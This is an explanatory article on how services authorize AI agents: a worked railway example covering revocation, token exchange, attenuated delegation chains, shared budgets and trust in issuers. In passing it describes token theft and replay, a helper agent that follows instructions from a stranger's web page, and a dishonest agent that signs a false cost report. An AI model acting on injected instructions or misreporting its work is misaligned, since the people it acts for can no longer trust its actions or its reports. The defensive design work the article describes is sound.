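The 20:15 figure applies if the railway last asked just before Dana withdrew her permission. If it last asked at 20:11, it would ask again at 20:14 and refuse the token then.

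When a service checks tokens locally, revocation takes effect mainly because tokens expire quickly. Once the token expires, the agent's platform has to request another, and the authorization server refuses. If the token had been valid for a day, a local check could have kept accepting it until it expired. Lifetimes can't shrink indefinitely, though, because each renewal requires another request to the authorization server.

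Kasselman and colleagues describe another option, in which the service subscribes to security notices. When Dana withdraws her permission, the authorization server sends a notice, and rail.example must stop relying on the token and on any saved answer about it. The service avoids a query for each request, but it may keep accepting the token if the notice is late or never arrives.

rail.example could also vary its checks by what is at stake. An agent may look up two hundred fares before it buys one ticket. If the railway checks the token locally for the searches and asks the authorization server only before the purchase, one extra message protects the request that costs Dana money.

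### House rules and the log

A valid token shows what the authorization server has permitted, but the railway may still refuse to sell. Bertocci advises services to consider a token's permissions together with whatever else they know about the request, and lets them decide how. rail.example might refuse the agent because Dana's card has expired, or because the same agent has tried to buy tickets for fifty customers in the past minute.

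For an unusually expensive purchase, the railway might want Dana's approval again. Kasselman and colleagues describe how the authorization server can send a request to her phone, outside the agent's control. They do not accept a click on "approve" in the agent's own window as authorization. The agent should first have the authorization server record that click as a grant.

Finally, rail.example records its decision. Kasselman and colleagues call for durable logs that show any later tampering. A useful entry would contain the time, Dana's account, the agent, the permission number, the price, the outcome and, if the railway refused, the check that failed. The log should identify the token by its number or a hash. If it contained whole tokens, anyone who could read it could copy and use an unexpired one, unless the service also required proof that the sender holds the key.

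### Three requests

Each of the following requests arrives before 20:20 on Thursday and before anyone has bought a ticket with permission P-318. The third goes to hotels.example, an imaginary booking site that belongs to the same company as the railway and trusts the same authorization server.

| Request | Sent to | Result | Deciding check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 4471 orders one ticket for 94 euros | rail.example | Accepted | All checks pass |
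| Agent 4471 orders one ticket for 140 euros | rail.example | Refused | Price limit in "authorization_details" |
| A thief presents a copy of the token | hotels.example | Refused | Audience |

The 140-euro order comes from the right agent with a genuine token and a valid proof, so "invalid_token" would be a misleading error. Zehavi's draft would standardise an error for a permission that is too narrow and include information on how to fix it. The agent could then ask Dana to approve the higher price.

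At hotels.example, the thief's copy of the token passes the signature and issuer checks because the site trusts the same authorization server. It fails the audience check because the token was issued for booking.rail.example. Even if hotels.example skipped that check, the thief would need a proof signed with the agent platform's key. A proof copied from a request to the railway would fail because it contains the railway's address.

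Fett and colleagues consider the key the more dependable of the two protections. They acknowledge that a correct audience can prevent this kind of theft, but report that many organisations have found issuing a separate token for each service too cumbersome.

### Why an MCP server must not pass the token on

An honest service can make much the same request as the thief. Suppose rail.example sells tickets to agents through an MCP server, and some journeys end with a bus ride, which the server books at bus.example. The easiest way to book it would be to forward the token the agent sent. Developers call this token passthrough, and MCP's rules forbid it.

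If bus.example checks the audience, it will reject the forwarded token. Passthrough works only if bus.example accepts tokens meant for other services, but then it would accept them from anyone who had received one. Fett and colleagues describe the resulting attack, in which a fake or compromised service collects the tokens that agents send it and uses them elsewhere.

Forwarding a token also makes logs inaccurate. The token names agent 4471, so bus.example would record the railway server's request as coming from the agent. Each additional system that handles a token is also another place it can leak. Kasselman and colleagues describe an attacker who finds a token in a log file or crash report and uses it for a new transaction with a larger amount. They advise against forwarding even between the programs that make up a single service. Those programs can instead use a transaction token, which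 is valid for one transaction with fixed details and does not work as an access token.

To call another service, the railway's server can use token exchange, a procedure that Jones and colleagues define. It sends the agent's token to the authorization server, identifies itself with its own credentials and names bus.example as the destination. The authorization server returns a new token with bus.example as the audience. This token can have a narrower scope and a much shorter life, such as the one minute in Jones and colleagues' example.

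The authorization server asks the server requesting the exchange for its own credentials because otherwise anyone with a stolen token could trade it for tokens at other services. The exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one. If Dana withdraws her permission afterward, the token for bus.example may remain valid until it expires, unless the authorization server has been set up to cancel both.

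## How can a service check authority that has passed through several agents?

Agents also pass work to one another. Suppose Dana plans a second trip and approves permission P-402, which covers an outward and a return ticket from rail.example for at most 120 euros in total. Agent 4471 gives each journey to a different helper agent. The outward helper picks a train and leaves the payment to a checkout agent. Different companies run these agents, so rail.example receives an order from a checkout agent that neither it nor Dana has dealt with before.

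Token exchange would nest the outward helper and agent 4471 inside the checkout agent's "act" field. Asor (2026) points out in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, an Internet-Draft, that these nested names are only a history for audits and that the service doesn't use them to enforce anything. The names also don't include limits, so rail.example could see that agent 4471 passed the job to the helper, but not whether it allowed the helper to spend 80 euros or 800.

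The authorization server can refuse to widen a permission at each exchange. That may be all the railway needs if it runs the server and every agent goes back to it for every handover. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, objects that each handover has to wait for the server and that agents cannot delegate while it is down. The finished token also contains no evidence of the earlier limits, so a service that does not run the server has to trust that it never widened the permission.

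### Authority that can only shrink

Attenuation means passing on authority that is equal to or narrower than one's own. Let P₀ be the set of actions that the first token permits, and Pₙ the set that remains after n handovers. The rule is then:

Pₙ ⊆ Pₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

Niyikiza defines each set as pairs of a tool and the arguments an agent may give it, such as "buy ticket" with "Lyon, 75 euros". Nobody can list every pair, so the service compares the limits on the arguments instead. A price limit of 80 euros falls within a limit of 120, and a Thursday deadline falls within a Friday one.

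Some comparisons between parent and child tokens are easy to get wrong. If agent 4471 leaves the price limit out of the helper's token, the helper can buy a ticket at any price, which gives it more authority than agent 4471 has. Asor therefore requires every limit in the parent token to reappear in the child, either unchanged or stricter. Another error can occur when the parent permits tickets to Lyon or Marseille and the child permits tickets to anywhere except Lyon. The child's rule would allow a ticket to Paris, even though it is worded as a restriction, so Niyikiza's rules reject it.

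The two drafts differ on whether a child token may add a limit that its parent lacked. Asor's draft allows this, but Niyikiza's forbids it once the parent restricts any of the tool's arguments, because the service must then refuse every argument the parent did not name. For example, a helper that added a limit on seat class would have to send a seat class with each order, and the service would refuse the order because the parent token does not name that argument.

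### Macaroons

In 2014, Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced macaroons, tokens whose holders can add limits without contacting the issuer. Macaroons use a keyed hash, or HMAC, which computes a fixed-length number from a secret key and a text. Only someone with the key can compute the number, and the key cannot be recovered from it.

Suppose that K is a secret key known only to rail.example. A macaroon for Dana's trip would grow like this:

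```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "permission P-402")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "at most 120 euros")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "at most 80 euros")
s3 = HMAC(s2, "outward journey only")
```

The railway computes s0 and s1, and gives agent 4471 the first two texts and s1. Agent 4471 adds its own limit, computes s2 from it using s1 as the key, and passes the three texts and s2 to the outward helper. The outward helper does the same with its own limit and gives the checkout agent all four texts and s3. Each agent receives only the latest result, which serves as the key for the next step.

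When the order arrives, rail.example starts from K, recomputes the four numbers and compares the last one with s3. It then tests the order against every limit in the list, so it never has to work out whether one limit is narrower than another. The checkout agent cannot remove "at most 80 euros", because it would need s1 to compute a new chain and has only s3. If it added "at most 500 euros", the order would still have to satisfy the limit of 80.

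Checking a macaroon takes the same key as making one, which is a weakness when more than one service needs to check them. Anyone who has K can compute s0 and continue from there with any limits they like. This does no harm while rail.example is the only service that checks its macaroons, because it controls its own bookings anyway. If bus.example also wanted to check them, rail.example would have to share K. Then bus.example, or a thief who broke in there, could forge a permission from Dana that nobody could distinguish from a real one. bus.example could instead send each macaroon to rail.example for checking, but this would take a message every time.

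*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, proposes Delegation Capability Tokens, which build on macaroons. Most of the paper concerns delegation more broadly, including who is responsible when a task goes wrong. It warns about long chains in which every agent carries out any instruction that does not break a firm rule, so that a misunderstanding at the start passes down the whole chain. Attenuation would limit how much Dana could lose from such a misunderstanding, but the agents might still buy the wrong ticket. According to *AIP* (Prakash, 2026), the tokens are a proposal without a protocol or working code.

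Prakash also considers macaroon limits too simple to express budgets or deadlines. That seems too harsh, because Niyikiza describes the limits as free-form conditions that the service evaluates, and a price ceiling is easy to write as such a condition.

### Chains of signatures

Public keys remove the need to share a secret. Each token names the public key of its holder, and the holder signs the next token with the matching secret key:

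| Token | Limits | Holder | Signer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two tickets, at most 120 euros in total | Agent 4471 | rail.example's authorization server |
| 1 | One outward ticket, at most 80 euros | Outward helper | Agent 4471 |
| 2 | One outward ticket, at most 80 euros | Checkout agent | Outward helper |

The checkout agent sends all three tokens. rail.example checks token 0 with the authorization server's public key, then uses agent 4471's public key, found in token 0, to check token 1. It uses the helper's key, found in token 1, to check token 2. It also compares the limits in each token with those in the token before. Finally, it requires the checkout agent to sign the request with the key named in token 2. bus.example could make the same checks with the same public keys, and this would not let it forge a chain.

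The checkout agent has a copy of token 0, so it might try to present that token alone and spend 120 euros. To do that, it would need a signature made with agent 4471's secret key. A macaroon uses a one-way hash to prevent an agent from dropping a limit. The tokens here rely on proof of possession instead, so a service that doesn't check it loses the protection.

When Niyikiza announced the draft on the IETF's OAuth mailing list in June 2026, a participant named Neil objected that the earlier tokens remain valid, and asked what would stop an agent from sending one back to the agent that had issued the work. For services, the draft requires a signature from the right key. Agents that accept tokens from each other would need to check for it too. But a signature can't take authority away from the original holder. Asor acknowledges that agent 4471 keeps its 120-euro token after giving the helper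 a narrower one.

Biscuit is an open token format that uses a chain of signed blocks. It expresses limits in Datalog, a small logic language, which allows detailed rules but requires the service to run a logic engine. Prakash considers Biscuit the best existing format, but notes that it does not define how to find an agent's public key or how to send a token to an MCP server. Two companies that both use Biscuit could still be unable to read each other's permissions.

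### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash, of the Indian School of Business, designed the Agent Identity Protocol to supply the missing parts. For a request that involves no handover, an agent sends a compact token, which is an ordinary signed JWT of 356 bytes. For a longer chain it uses Biscuit, with three types of block:

| Block | Signer | Contents | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The person or system that starts the chain | Permitted tools, budget, maximum number of handovers, expiry time | Train tickets, 120 euros, three handovers, 30 minutes |
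| Delegation, one per handover | The agent that passes on the work | Both agents' names, narrower limits, purpose | Agent 4471 to the outward helper, 80 euros, "outward journey" |
| Completion, optional | The agent that did the work | Hash of the result, status, cost | Checkout agent, completed, 75 euros |

A long-lived agent has a name under a web domain, where services can look up its public key. A helper that exists for a few minutes can use its public key as its name, so services don't need to look it up. The completion block lets Dana's platform trace the whole errand from a single token, but the agent that did the work writes the block, so a dishonest checkout agent could report a false cost and sign it. Prakash lets the agent that assigned the work, or an outside party, add a second signature after checking the result.

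Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The version written in Rust, a fast programming language, took 0.049 milliseconds on average to verify a compact token. A chained token with a chain of five took less than a millisecond to verify, and each handover added 340 to 380 bytes. Prakash also had one agent delegate a task to another, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the model for both. Over ten runs, the token operations took 2.35 milliseconds on average out of 2.7 seconds, and the model accounted for nearly all the rest. These measurements were made on a single computer, so they leave out network delays.

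The security result sounds stronger than it is. The protocol rejected all 600 attack attempts, but these were six attacks repeated 100 times each. In the six attacks, an agent:

- used a tool outside its limits
- delegated more often than the first block allowed
- presented an expired token
- presented a token signed with the wrong key
- left the purpose of a handover blank
- altered a character in a token

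Each of these breaks a rule that the software tests every time, so repeating an attempt shows little more than trying it once. An ordinary signed token stopped four of the six. It has no rules about the other two, excessive handovers and a blank purpose. The rule against a blank purpose is easy to satisfy, because an agent could enter a single meaningless word.

The tests therefore show that the software applies its own rules. They did not include an attacker who had stolen an agent's key, or one who reused a captured token before it expired. Prakash acknowledges that the protocol does not defend against stolen keys and relies mainly on other protections against reused tokens. Nobody has yet run the protocol with real users, and Prakash still plans to compare it with a full OAuth system.

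In *AGENTCAP*, Suresh and Gao (2026) tested a chain in a more closed setting. Their AgentCap system puts a gateway between a group of agents and their tools. For every request, the gateway works back from the last token to the first. At each step it checks the signature, compares the token's limits with a copy of its parent token's limits, and checks whether the token has been revoked. Checking a three-level chain took about 0.15 milliseconds, and the gateway rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session.

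AgentCap relies on one trusted policy engine and one gateway that every agent has to go through. Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately run agents for future work, so their design does not yet cover Dana's case, where the agents belong to different companies.

### Two drafts at the IETF

*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the authorization server involved at every handover. The server issues each new token and adds a record to the "delegation_chain" field. Each record identifies the two agents and the time of the handover, and may include the limits. The "act" field still identifies the current agent and must match the newest record. Niyikiza's design builds the chain of signatures described above from JWTs and the "authorization_details" field.

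| | Niyikiza | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who signs a handover | The agent that delegates | The authorization server, and preferably the agent too |
| Contact with the server | Only for the first token | At every handover |
| What the service receives | Every token in the chain | One token with a record of each handover |
| How agents appear | As public keys | By name |
| Asking the user about a new agent | Left to extensions | The server can pause and ask |
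| Maximum length | The issuer chooses | Five handovers recommended |

With Niyikiza's chain, rail.example can check more for itself. It can compare the limits at every step, and the final proof, unlike a DPoP proof, covers the request's arguments.

Each token also contains a hash of its parent, so an agent cannot move it to another chain. Suppose the outward helper works for both Dana and another customer, Omar, and holds a similar token for each. The helper uses Dana's token to create one for the checkout agent. Without the hash, the checkout agent could attach its token to Omar's chain, because the helper's key appears in both chains, and rail.example would count the ticket against Omar's permission.

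However, the chain does not name Dana. Niyikiza deliberately leaves out the "sub" field because any agent along the way could write anything there. rail.example would learn which keys had signed, but would need another way to connect the first key to Dana's account.

The draft by Liu and colleagues keeps Dana in the "sub" field throughout. The server can also show her the checkout agent's name and wait for her approval, which the draft recommends for payments and for any agent she has not authorized before. However, the service depends more on the server. A record may omit the limits, and then rail.example sees only the final ones and cannot confirm that they narrowed along the way. If the record includes the limits, they may be in a policy language too complex for software to compare reliably, and the draft then lets the service rely on the server's signature. If the delegating agent also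 signs, a compromised server cannot invent a handover on its own.

The records are also large. Each typically adds 500 to 1,000 bytes, so five records could take up to 5 of the roughly 8 kilobytes that many web servers accept in a request's headers. The server that issues the token can store the records and put only a reference in the token, but then the service has to fetch them.

In Asor's view, the approaches differ mainly in whether a server takes part in each handover. A server that does can apply the limits directly, so the token needs to contain proofs only for services that cannot reach such a server. Liu and colleagues' approach would be a smaller change for rail.example, which runs its own authorization server. A chain of signatures would suit the railway better if agents from many companies delegated often, or if bus.example had to check the same permission without contacting rail.example.

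Neither Niyikiza's draft nor Liu and colleagues' is a standard. The IETF lists both as individual submissions, and their June 2026 versions expire in December. There are several similar proposals. One from Huawei, *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026), lets an application sign narrower tokens for other applications without contacting the server.

### Two valid tokens and one budget

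It is unclear whether the outward or the return ticket will cost more, so agent 4471 gives each helper a limit of 80 euros. Each token obeys the attenuation rule, since 80 euros is less than the agent's own limit of 120, but together the tokens permit 160 euros of spending.

If B is Dana's budget and bᵢ is the limit in helper i's token, attenuation guarantees only that each limit fits on its own:

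bᵢ ≤ B for every helper i

Dana needs a limit on the sum of what the helpers actually spend, where xᵢ is the amount helper i has spent:

x₁ + x₂ + … ≤ B

A service cannot establish this by checking a single chain. The return helper's chain leads from its own token back to Dana's permission and contains nothing about the outward helper. Agent 4471 could also spend money with its own token, which is still valid. Adding more helpers makes the problem worse, because each could receive up to 120 euros without breaking the rule.

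rail.example can solve this by keeping a running total for permission P-402, which is the starting point of both chains. Suppose the outward ticket costs 75 euros and the return ticket 70:

| Order | Limit in token | Already spent | Attenuation only | With a running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outward, 75 euros | 80 euros | 0 euros | Accepted | Accepted, total now 75 |
| Return, 70 euros | 80 euros | 75 euros | Accepted | Refused, total would be 145 |

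As with the one-ticket limit, the railway has to reserve the money before it charges Dana's card. It also has to count tickets, because the two helpers and agent 4471 all hold tokens that permit at least one.

Agent 4471 could avoid the problem by dividing the money into shares that add up to 120 euros, such as 70 and 50. This needs no shared record, but a confused agent could get the sum wrong, and the service could not detect the mistake from either chain alone. A fixed division can also block purchases that Dana can afford. If the outward ticket cost 75 euros and the return 40, the total of 115 would be within her budget, but the outward helper could not pay because its limit would be 70. With a running total, both helpers can keep their 80-euro limits, and the second order fails only if it would take the total over 120 euros.

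The designs mostly leave tracking this total to someone else. Budgets in the Agent Identity Protocol are ceilings for single tokens, and Prakash makes the software that runs the agents responsible for adding up the spending. rail.example cannot rely on that software, for the same reasons it cannot rely on any framework-level control. Asor states that the token format does not limit how many children a parent may have, and leaves this to the issuer. Niyikiza does not limit how often an agent makes a permitted call. Suresh and Gao's gateway checks how much of a token's budget remains, but that budget is a number of calls. Its delegation rule also compares each child only with its parent, not with the parent's other children.

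A running total also reduces the benefit of checking a chain offline, because the service has to consult a record that changes with every sale. This is a small burden for rail.example, because it has to keep a database of bookings anyway, and Niyikiza already requires services to remember which proofs they have accepted for payments and other irreversible actions.

Enforcing the spending limit becomes harder when Dana's 120 euros cover both rail.example and bus.example. Neither company can see the other's sales, so the issuer of the permission has to track the total, and each company has to reserve money with the issuer before it sells a ticket. The issuer could instead assign 80 euros to the railway and 40 to the bus company in advance, but this fixed division could again cause a company to refuse a trip that Dana can afford.

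### Withdrawing permission partway along

Suppose agent 4471's platform discovers that the outward helper has been following instructions from a stranger's web page. It withdraws the helper's permission, but the helper has already given the checkout agent a token with a valid signature. Liu and colleagues specify how far each withdrawal should reach. For Dana's trip, their rules would work like this:

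| What someone withdraws | Who can no longer buy | Who still can |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's permission P-402 | All four agents | Nobody |
| Agent 4471's grant to the outward helper | Outward helper, checkout agent | Agent 4471, return helper |
| The checkout agent's own token | Checkout agent | Agent 4471, both helpers |

In the last case, the outward helper could appoint another checkout agent. If the helper is the problem, the platform has to withdraw the helper's permission, not just the checkout agent's token.

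rail.example can apply these rules only if it checks the status of every token in the chain. The checkout agent's own token may still look fine after agent 4471 has withdrawn the helper's. Asor has the service consult a status list, a published file that marks revoked tokens, for each token that refers to one. The service can keep a copy of the list, so it does not need to send a query for every order. But if the railway downloaded the list at 20:10 and will not download it again until 20:25, a withdrawal at 20:12 could go unnoticed for 13 minutes.

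Introspection gives a more current answer, but a chain of three tokens may take three queries, possibly to different companies. Liu and colleagues consider this impractical for some busy services and for chains that cross organisations, so in those cases they allow services to rely on notices of withdrawal and on tokens that last 5 to 15 minutes. Their draft requires the delegating agent's token to be valid at each handover, but does not require the new token to expire by the time that token does. Niyikiza, Asor and Prakash do not let a token outlast the one it was derived from, so in their designs a short lifetime for the first token also limits all later ones.

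The offline designs offer less support for revocation. Niyikiza leaves revocation of individual tokens to a possible later document, and describes its absence as a tradeoff for checking tokens without a server. Prakash recommends lifetimes of under an hour and allows for revocation lists, but neither version of the software enforces them. Even with a lifetime that short, a misled helper could spend its 80 euros before its token expires.

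Sweeney takes the opposite approach in a July 2026 draft that includes real-time revocation for a whole branch of a chain. In Asor's description, the design uses a server that tracks the current state of every grant and can immediately refuse a revoked agent or any agent below it. The server has to be available whenever an agent acts. That requirement is excessive for a search of train times, where a recent copy of a status list would usually be enough. For a purchase from a budget shared between companies, the service has to contact the issuer anyway to reserve the money, and the issuer could report in the same reply whether anyone has withdrawn a token in the chain.

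## How does a service decide whose tokens to trust?

Anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a statement that Dana lets an agent spend 120 euros. The signature will be valid, because a signature proves only that the holder of a particular key signed the text. So rail.example keeps a list of issuers whose statements it accepts, and refuses statements from all others even when the signatures are valid. For Dana's private trips, the list needed only one entry, the railway's own authorization server.

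Each entry also has to limit what the issuer may vouch for. An employer can confirm who its staff are, but it has no authority over their private accounts. An AI company knows which of its agents sent a request, but may know only the email address of the person behind it.

### The service's own authorization server

When Dana connects an agent to her private railway account, she logs in at rail.example's authorization server and approves the details there. The server can confirm her login and approval because it handled both. The agent platform cannot forge an approval because the booking system accepts only tokens signed by that server.

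The railway could issue a token that Dana never approved, but it already controls the bookings. If a separate company runs the server that issues tokens, that company could issue unapproved tokens for any customer, and the railway could not tell them from approved ones.

This arrangement requires little trust in outsiders, but users have to approve many connections. Suppose Dana works for Harbour Foods, an imaginary company whose 200 employees each connect an agent to 15 services. Together they would go through 3,000 consent screens. *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (Carleton, 2026) reports that MCP users have complained about such repeated prompts. Administrators can also lose track of which agents can reach which systems, as *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak* (Agentic AI Foundation) warns. OAuth connects two applications directly (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell,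 *Identity Assertion Authorization Grant*, 2025), so the employer's central login system has no record of the connection.

### The user's employer

Harbour Foods' staff already log in to their business accounts at rail.example through the company's identity provider. The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, which vendors sell as Cross App Access, extends that trust from logins to access by other applications, including agents. If Dana wants her agent to book a work trip, it works like this:

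1. Dana logs in to the agent platform through Harbour Foods' identity provider, which gives the platform an ID token as proof of the login.
2. The platform sends the ID token back to the identity provider and asks for a grant addressed to rail.example's authorization server, with the scope "tickets:buy".
3. The identity provider confirms that it issued the ID token to this same platform. It then applies the rules that Harbour Foods' administrator has set. It may allow fewer scopes than the platform requested, or require Dana to log in again with a stronger method.
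4. If the rules allow the request, the identity provider signs a grant that names Dana, the platform and the railway's authorization server.
5. The platform presents the grant to that server and identifies itself with its own credentials. The server checks the signature, the audience and whether the grant names this platform.
6. The server issues an ordinary access token, which the agent uses at the booking system.

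Dana sees no consent screen for the railway. In Parecki and colleagues' example, the grant lasts five minutes, but the access token the service issues in return lasts a day. If the railway used those lifetimes and checked tokens locally, it could keep selling to her agent for up to a day after Harbour Foods withdrew her access.

The identity provider vouches for who Dana is and for her employer's decision to let this platform use the railway on her behalf. It does not have to show that she asked for anything. Her employer, Harbour Foods, could therefore obtain a token in her name without her knowledge, and so could the vendor that runs its identity provider or a thief with the signing key. This adds little risk for a work account, because anyone who controls the identity provider can already log in as Dana. The risk would be serious if rail.example also let Harbour Foods' identity provider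 vouch for private accounts, so the railway has to restrict that provider to the company's own accounts.

The railway also makes the final decision. Its authorization server can refuse a grant or reduce the scopes under its own policy, as WorkOS's *Three identity vendors shipped the same agent access pattern in eight days* (2026) points out. In the 2025 version, the grant identifies the application but has no standard field for the individual agent or for a price limit, so rail.example would have to decide knowing that the request came from Dana's platform but not that it came from agent 4471.

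The grant is not yet a standard, but vendors are already using it. *Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant* (Parecki, McGuinness and Campbell, 2026) was still a working draft of the IETF's OAuth group in its version of 21 May 2026. In June, MCP's maintainers declared an extension for employer-managed access stable, and Carleton names Anthropic, Microsoft and Okta among the companies adopting the extension. Between 24 August and 1 September, Okta, Auth0 (which Okta owns) and Descope all released products or features that use the grant. WorkOS, which sells similar software, lists 14 companies with ready-made support in Okta's catalogue, including Atlassian, Notion and Slack.

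### The agent platform

Some agents work for a whole team. Harbour Foods, for example, might have a travel desk agent that rebooks cancelled trains for anyone in the company. No single employee's login suits it, and the person who creates such an agent usually has no authority to set up credentials with the railway. *Workload Authorization Grant* (Carleton, 2026) reports that companies end up sharing one credential among all their agents, so the service cannot tell which agent did what.

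The Workload Authorization Grant lets the agent platform vouch for each agent. In the August 2026 version of the draft, an administrator at Harbour Foods first makes an entry at rail.example's authorization server. It might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Issuer | harbour.agents.example |
| Customer account | Harbour Foods |
| Permission rule | Agents with the role "booker" may buy tickets |

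The administrator does this once for each platform and service. The authorization server uses the issuer's name to find the issuer's published keys. The entry contains no password or key, so the platform can replace a key without asking anyone to change the entry.

When the travel desk agent needs access, the platform signs a short statement about it. The agent sends the statement to login.rail.example in a token request with three fields:

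| Field | Value | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| resource | https://booking.rail.example/ | Names the system the agent wants to use |
| assertion | The signed statement | Identifies the agent and its roles |
| grant_type | urn:ietf:params:oauth:grant-type:jwt-bearer | Asks for an access token in return for a signed statement |

The decoded statement might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://harbour.agents.example",
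  "sub": "agent-7f3d",
  "aud": ["https://login.rail.example",
          "https://login.rail.example/token"],
  "iat": "Monday 09:00",
  "exp": "Monday 09:05",
  "jti": "grant-5512",
  "name": "Travel Desk Agent",
  "groups": ["travel"],
  "roles": ["booker"]
}
```

rail.example may never have encountered agent-7f3d before. The server handles the request as follows:

1. It looks for the issuer in its list and finds the entry for Harbour Foods.
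2. It checks the signature with that issuer's keys, then the audience and the expiry time.
3. It accepts the unfamiliar agent name. The draft forbids it to require advance registration of each agent.
4. It applies the permission rule. The role "booker" allows ticket purchases on Harbour Foods' account, and an agent with no matching role would get no permissions.
5. It issues a short-lived access token for the booking system. It must not issue a refresh token, which would let the agent renew its access without a new statement from the platform.

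The platform must never change the agent's name or give it to another agent. Otherwise, someone reading the railway's log could attribute an old purchase to the wrong agent. The display name, "Travel Desk Agent", can change, so rail.example must not base permissions on it.

The platform must use a separate issuer for every customer. If agents.example signed for all its customers under one name, a statement about a rival company's agent would pass the same issuer and signature checks as one about Harbour Foods' agent. The railway would have to check another field to tell the two customers apart, and a mistake there could let the rival's agent spend Harbour Foods' money. With separate issuers, the entry ties each statement to one customer. The authorization server must also keep each issuer's keys separate, so that a key from one customer's issuer can't validate a statement from another's.

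rail.example has to take the platform's word for everything in the statement. A dishonest platform, or an intruder there, could invent an agent and give it the role "booker". So could a Harbour Foods employee whom the platform allows to edit roles. The permission rule limits the damage to buying tickets on one company's account.

A thief could also use the statement until it expires, and Carleton lists proof of possession among the open issues. The August draft has no signal to tell a service that an agent has retired, and the platform just stops signing for it. If the platform retired agent-7f3d at 09:01 and the railway's access tokens lasted an hour, the agent could exchange its last statement for one just before 09:05 and keep buying tickets until about 10:05.

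The Workload Authorization Grant covers only agents that act on their own behalf, not those that act for a user. The draft also leaves combining the grant with the "act" field out of scope. The grant would suit the travel desk agent, but it could not by itself convey Dana's permission for a weekend ticket.

Engineers from Anthropic, Defakto, Okta, OpenAI and Ping Identity submitted the proposal to the IETF, according to Pogorelec's *Anthropic tests giving Claude agents their own credentials* (2026). Anthropic's *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026) announced the first support for it on 8 December. That support is in public beta for Claude Tag, where administrators choose which Slack channels can reach a system, and in private beta for Claude Managed Agents. Datadog and PostHog accept the grant at their MCP servers, and the pharmacy company CVS Health uses it to connect agents to its internal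 MCP servers. Datadog's own agents also use it to sign in and complete tasks for users. Datadog can then identify the agent, but the grant contains no evidence of what any user approved. Anthropic calls the grant an open standard, but it is still an IETF Internet-Draft, and in August most of its sections were placeholders.

A platform could also vouch for the user. McGuinness, who co-wrote the Identity Assertion grant, argues that an AI company could issue that grant in place of an employer, if the service trusts it to. Dana would tell her agent to connect to rail.example, and the platform would ask her to approve this connection. It would then sign a grant that identifies her, and the railway would link it to her account or open a new one. WorkOS's setup guide for services, auth.md, includes a version of this process.

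The danger is much greater here than with the travel desk agent. If the railway finds accounts by email address, a dishonest platform could supply any customer's address and get into that account. So rail.example would have to trust agents.example as much as it would trust a company that handles its logins. The railway could reduce the risk by having Dana log in there once to confirm the link, which would add one more screen.

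### Agents with their own published keys

An agent may come from a platform that has no agreement with anyone. Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, has proposed a protocol called AAuth for agents that present their own published keys. In outline, a service can check such an agent like this:

1. The agent's operator publishes a public key at a web address it controls.
2. The agent signs its request with the matching secret key and includes the address.
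3. The service fetches the public key from that address and checks the signature.

A service can check an agent's signatures against a public key published on the agent's web domain, with no shared password or earlier contact. The check establishes only that whoever controls the domain also controls the agent's key. No other party vouches for the agent, so a fraudster can buy a domain for a few euros, publish a key there and produce valid signatures. Someone who takes over an existing agent's domain can also publish a new key and act under that agent's name.

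A stable name is still useful because it lets rail.example limit the requests made under each name, block a name if its agent misbehaves, and treat an agent with a year of ordinary purchases differently from one that first appeared this morning. The service could also let a new agent look up public fares after checking only its key.

To buy a ticket from Dana's account, the agent also needs her permission, which it cannot supply by signing a statement about her. She has to approve the purchase with a party that rail.example trusts, such as rail.example's own authorization server. Rail.example can then use the published key to check that the agent presenting the permission is the one she approved.

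Hardt's proposal is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, according to *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026). A separate proposal by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White is also called AAuth, but it would extend OAuth.

### Fifty platforms and a thousand services

If 50 agent platforms each needed an arrangement with each of 1,000 services, there could be as many as 50 × 1,000 = 50,000 arrangements. The real number would be lower, since not every platform needs every service. With one intermediary that all of them trust, each party needs only one arrangement:

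| | Direct arrangements | Through one intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| All 50 platforms and 1,000 services | 50,000 | 1,050 |
| One more platform | 1,000 | 1 |
| One more service | 50 | 1 |

A service could probably manage 50 entries. The burden falls mainly on a new platform, which would have to persuade 1,000 services to add it. Most services would have little reason to do so until the platform had customers, and it would struggle to win customers without those services. Direct arrangements therefore favour platforms that are already large.

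For work accounts, the employer's identity provider can be the intermediary. Suppose Harbour Foods uses 5 agent platforms and 40 services. Each platform has a separate issuer for each customer, so the services would need 5 × 40 = 200 entries to trust the platforms directly, for Harbour Foods alone. If the platforms connect to the company's identity provider, which then signs grants for the services, the company needs only 5 + 40 = 45 connections. Many of the 40 connections to services may already exist, because staff use them to log in. Anthropic gives this as the reason to place an identity provider between agents and MCP servers.

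The saving applies within each employer, because each company has its own identity provider to connect. If 300 companies each used 5 platforms and 40 services, they would need 13,500 connections instead of 60,000.

The operator of the identity provider gains a good deal of power. It can cut off a platform from all 40 services at once, which is useful after a break-in but damaging if done by mistake. It can also see which services each employee's agents request access to, though not what they do with their access tokens afterward. A thief with the provider's signing key could get into all 40 services, and an outage at the provider would stop new grants for every agent.

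Whose tokens a service accepts also depends on which identity providers its vendor supports. WorkOS reports that when Anthropic made employer-managed access generally available for its MCP connectors in August, it supported only Okta. Companies that used another provider could not use the feature, even though the underlying draft is open to anyone. WorkOS cites Descope as a counterexample because its product accepts grants from Okta, Ping and other providers that follow the specifications.

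Dana's private account has no employer behind it. The intermediary there could be a trust registry, which is a published list of issuers that meet certain rules. It would work roughly as follows:

1. A platform applies, and the registry's operator checks who runs it and how it protects its keys.
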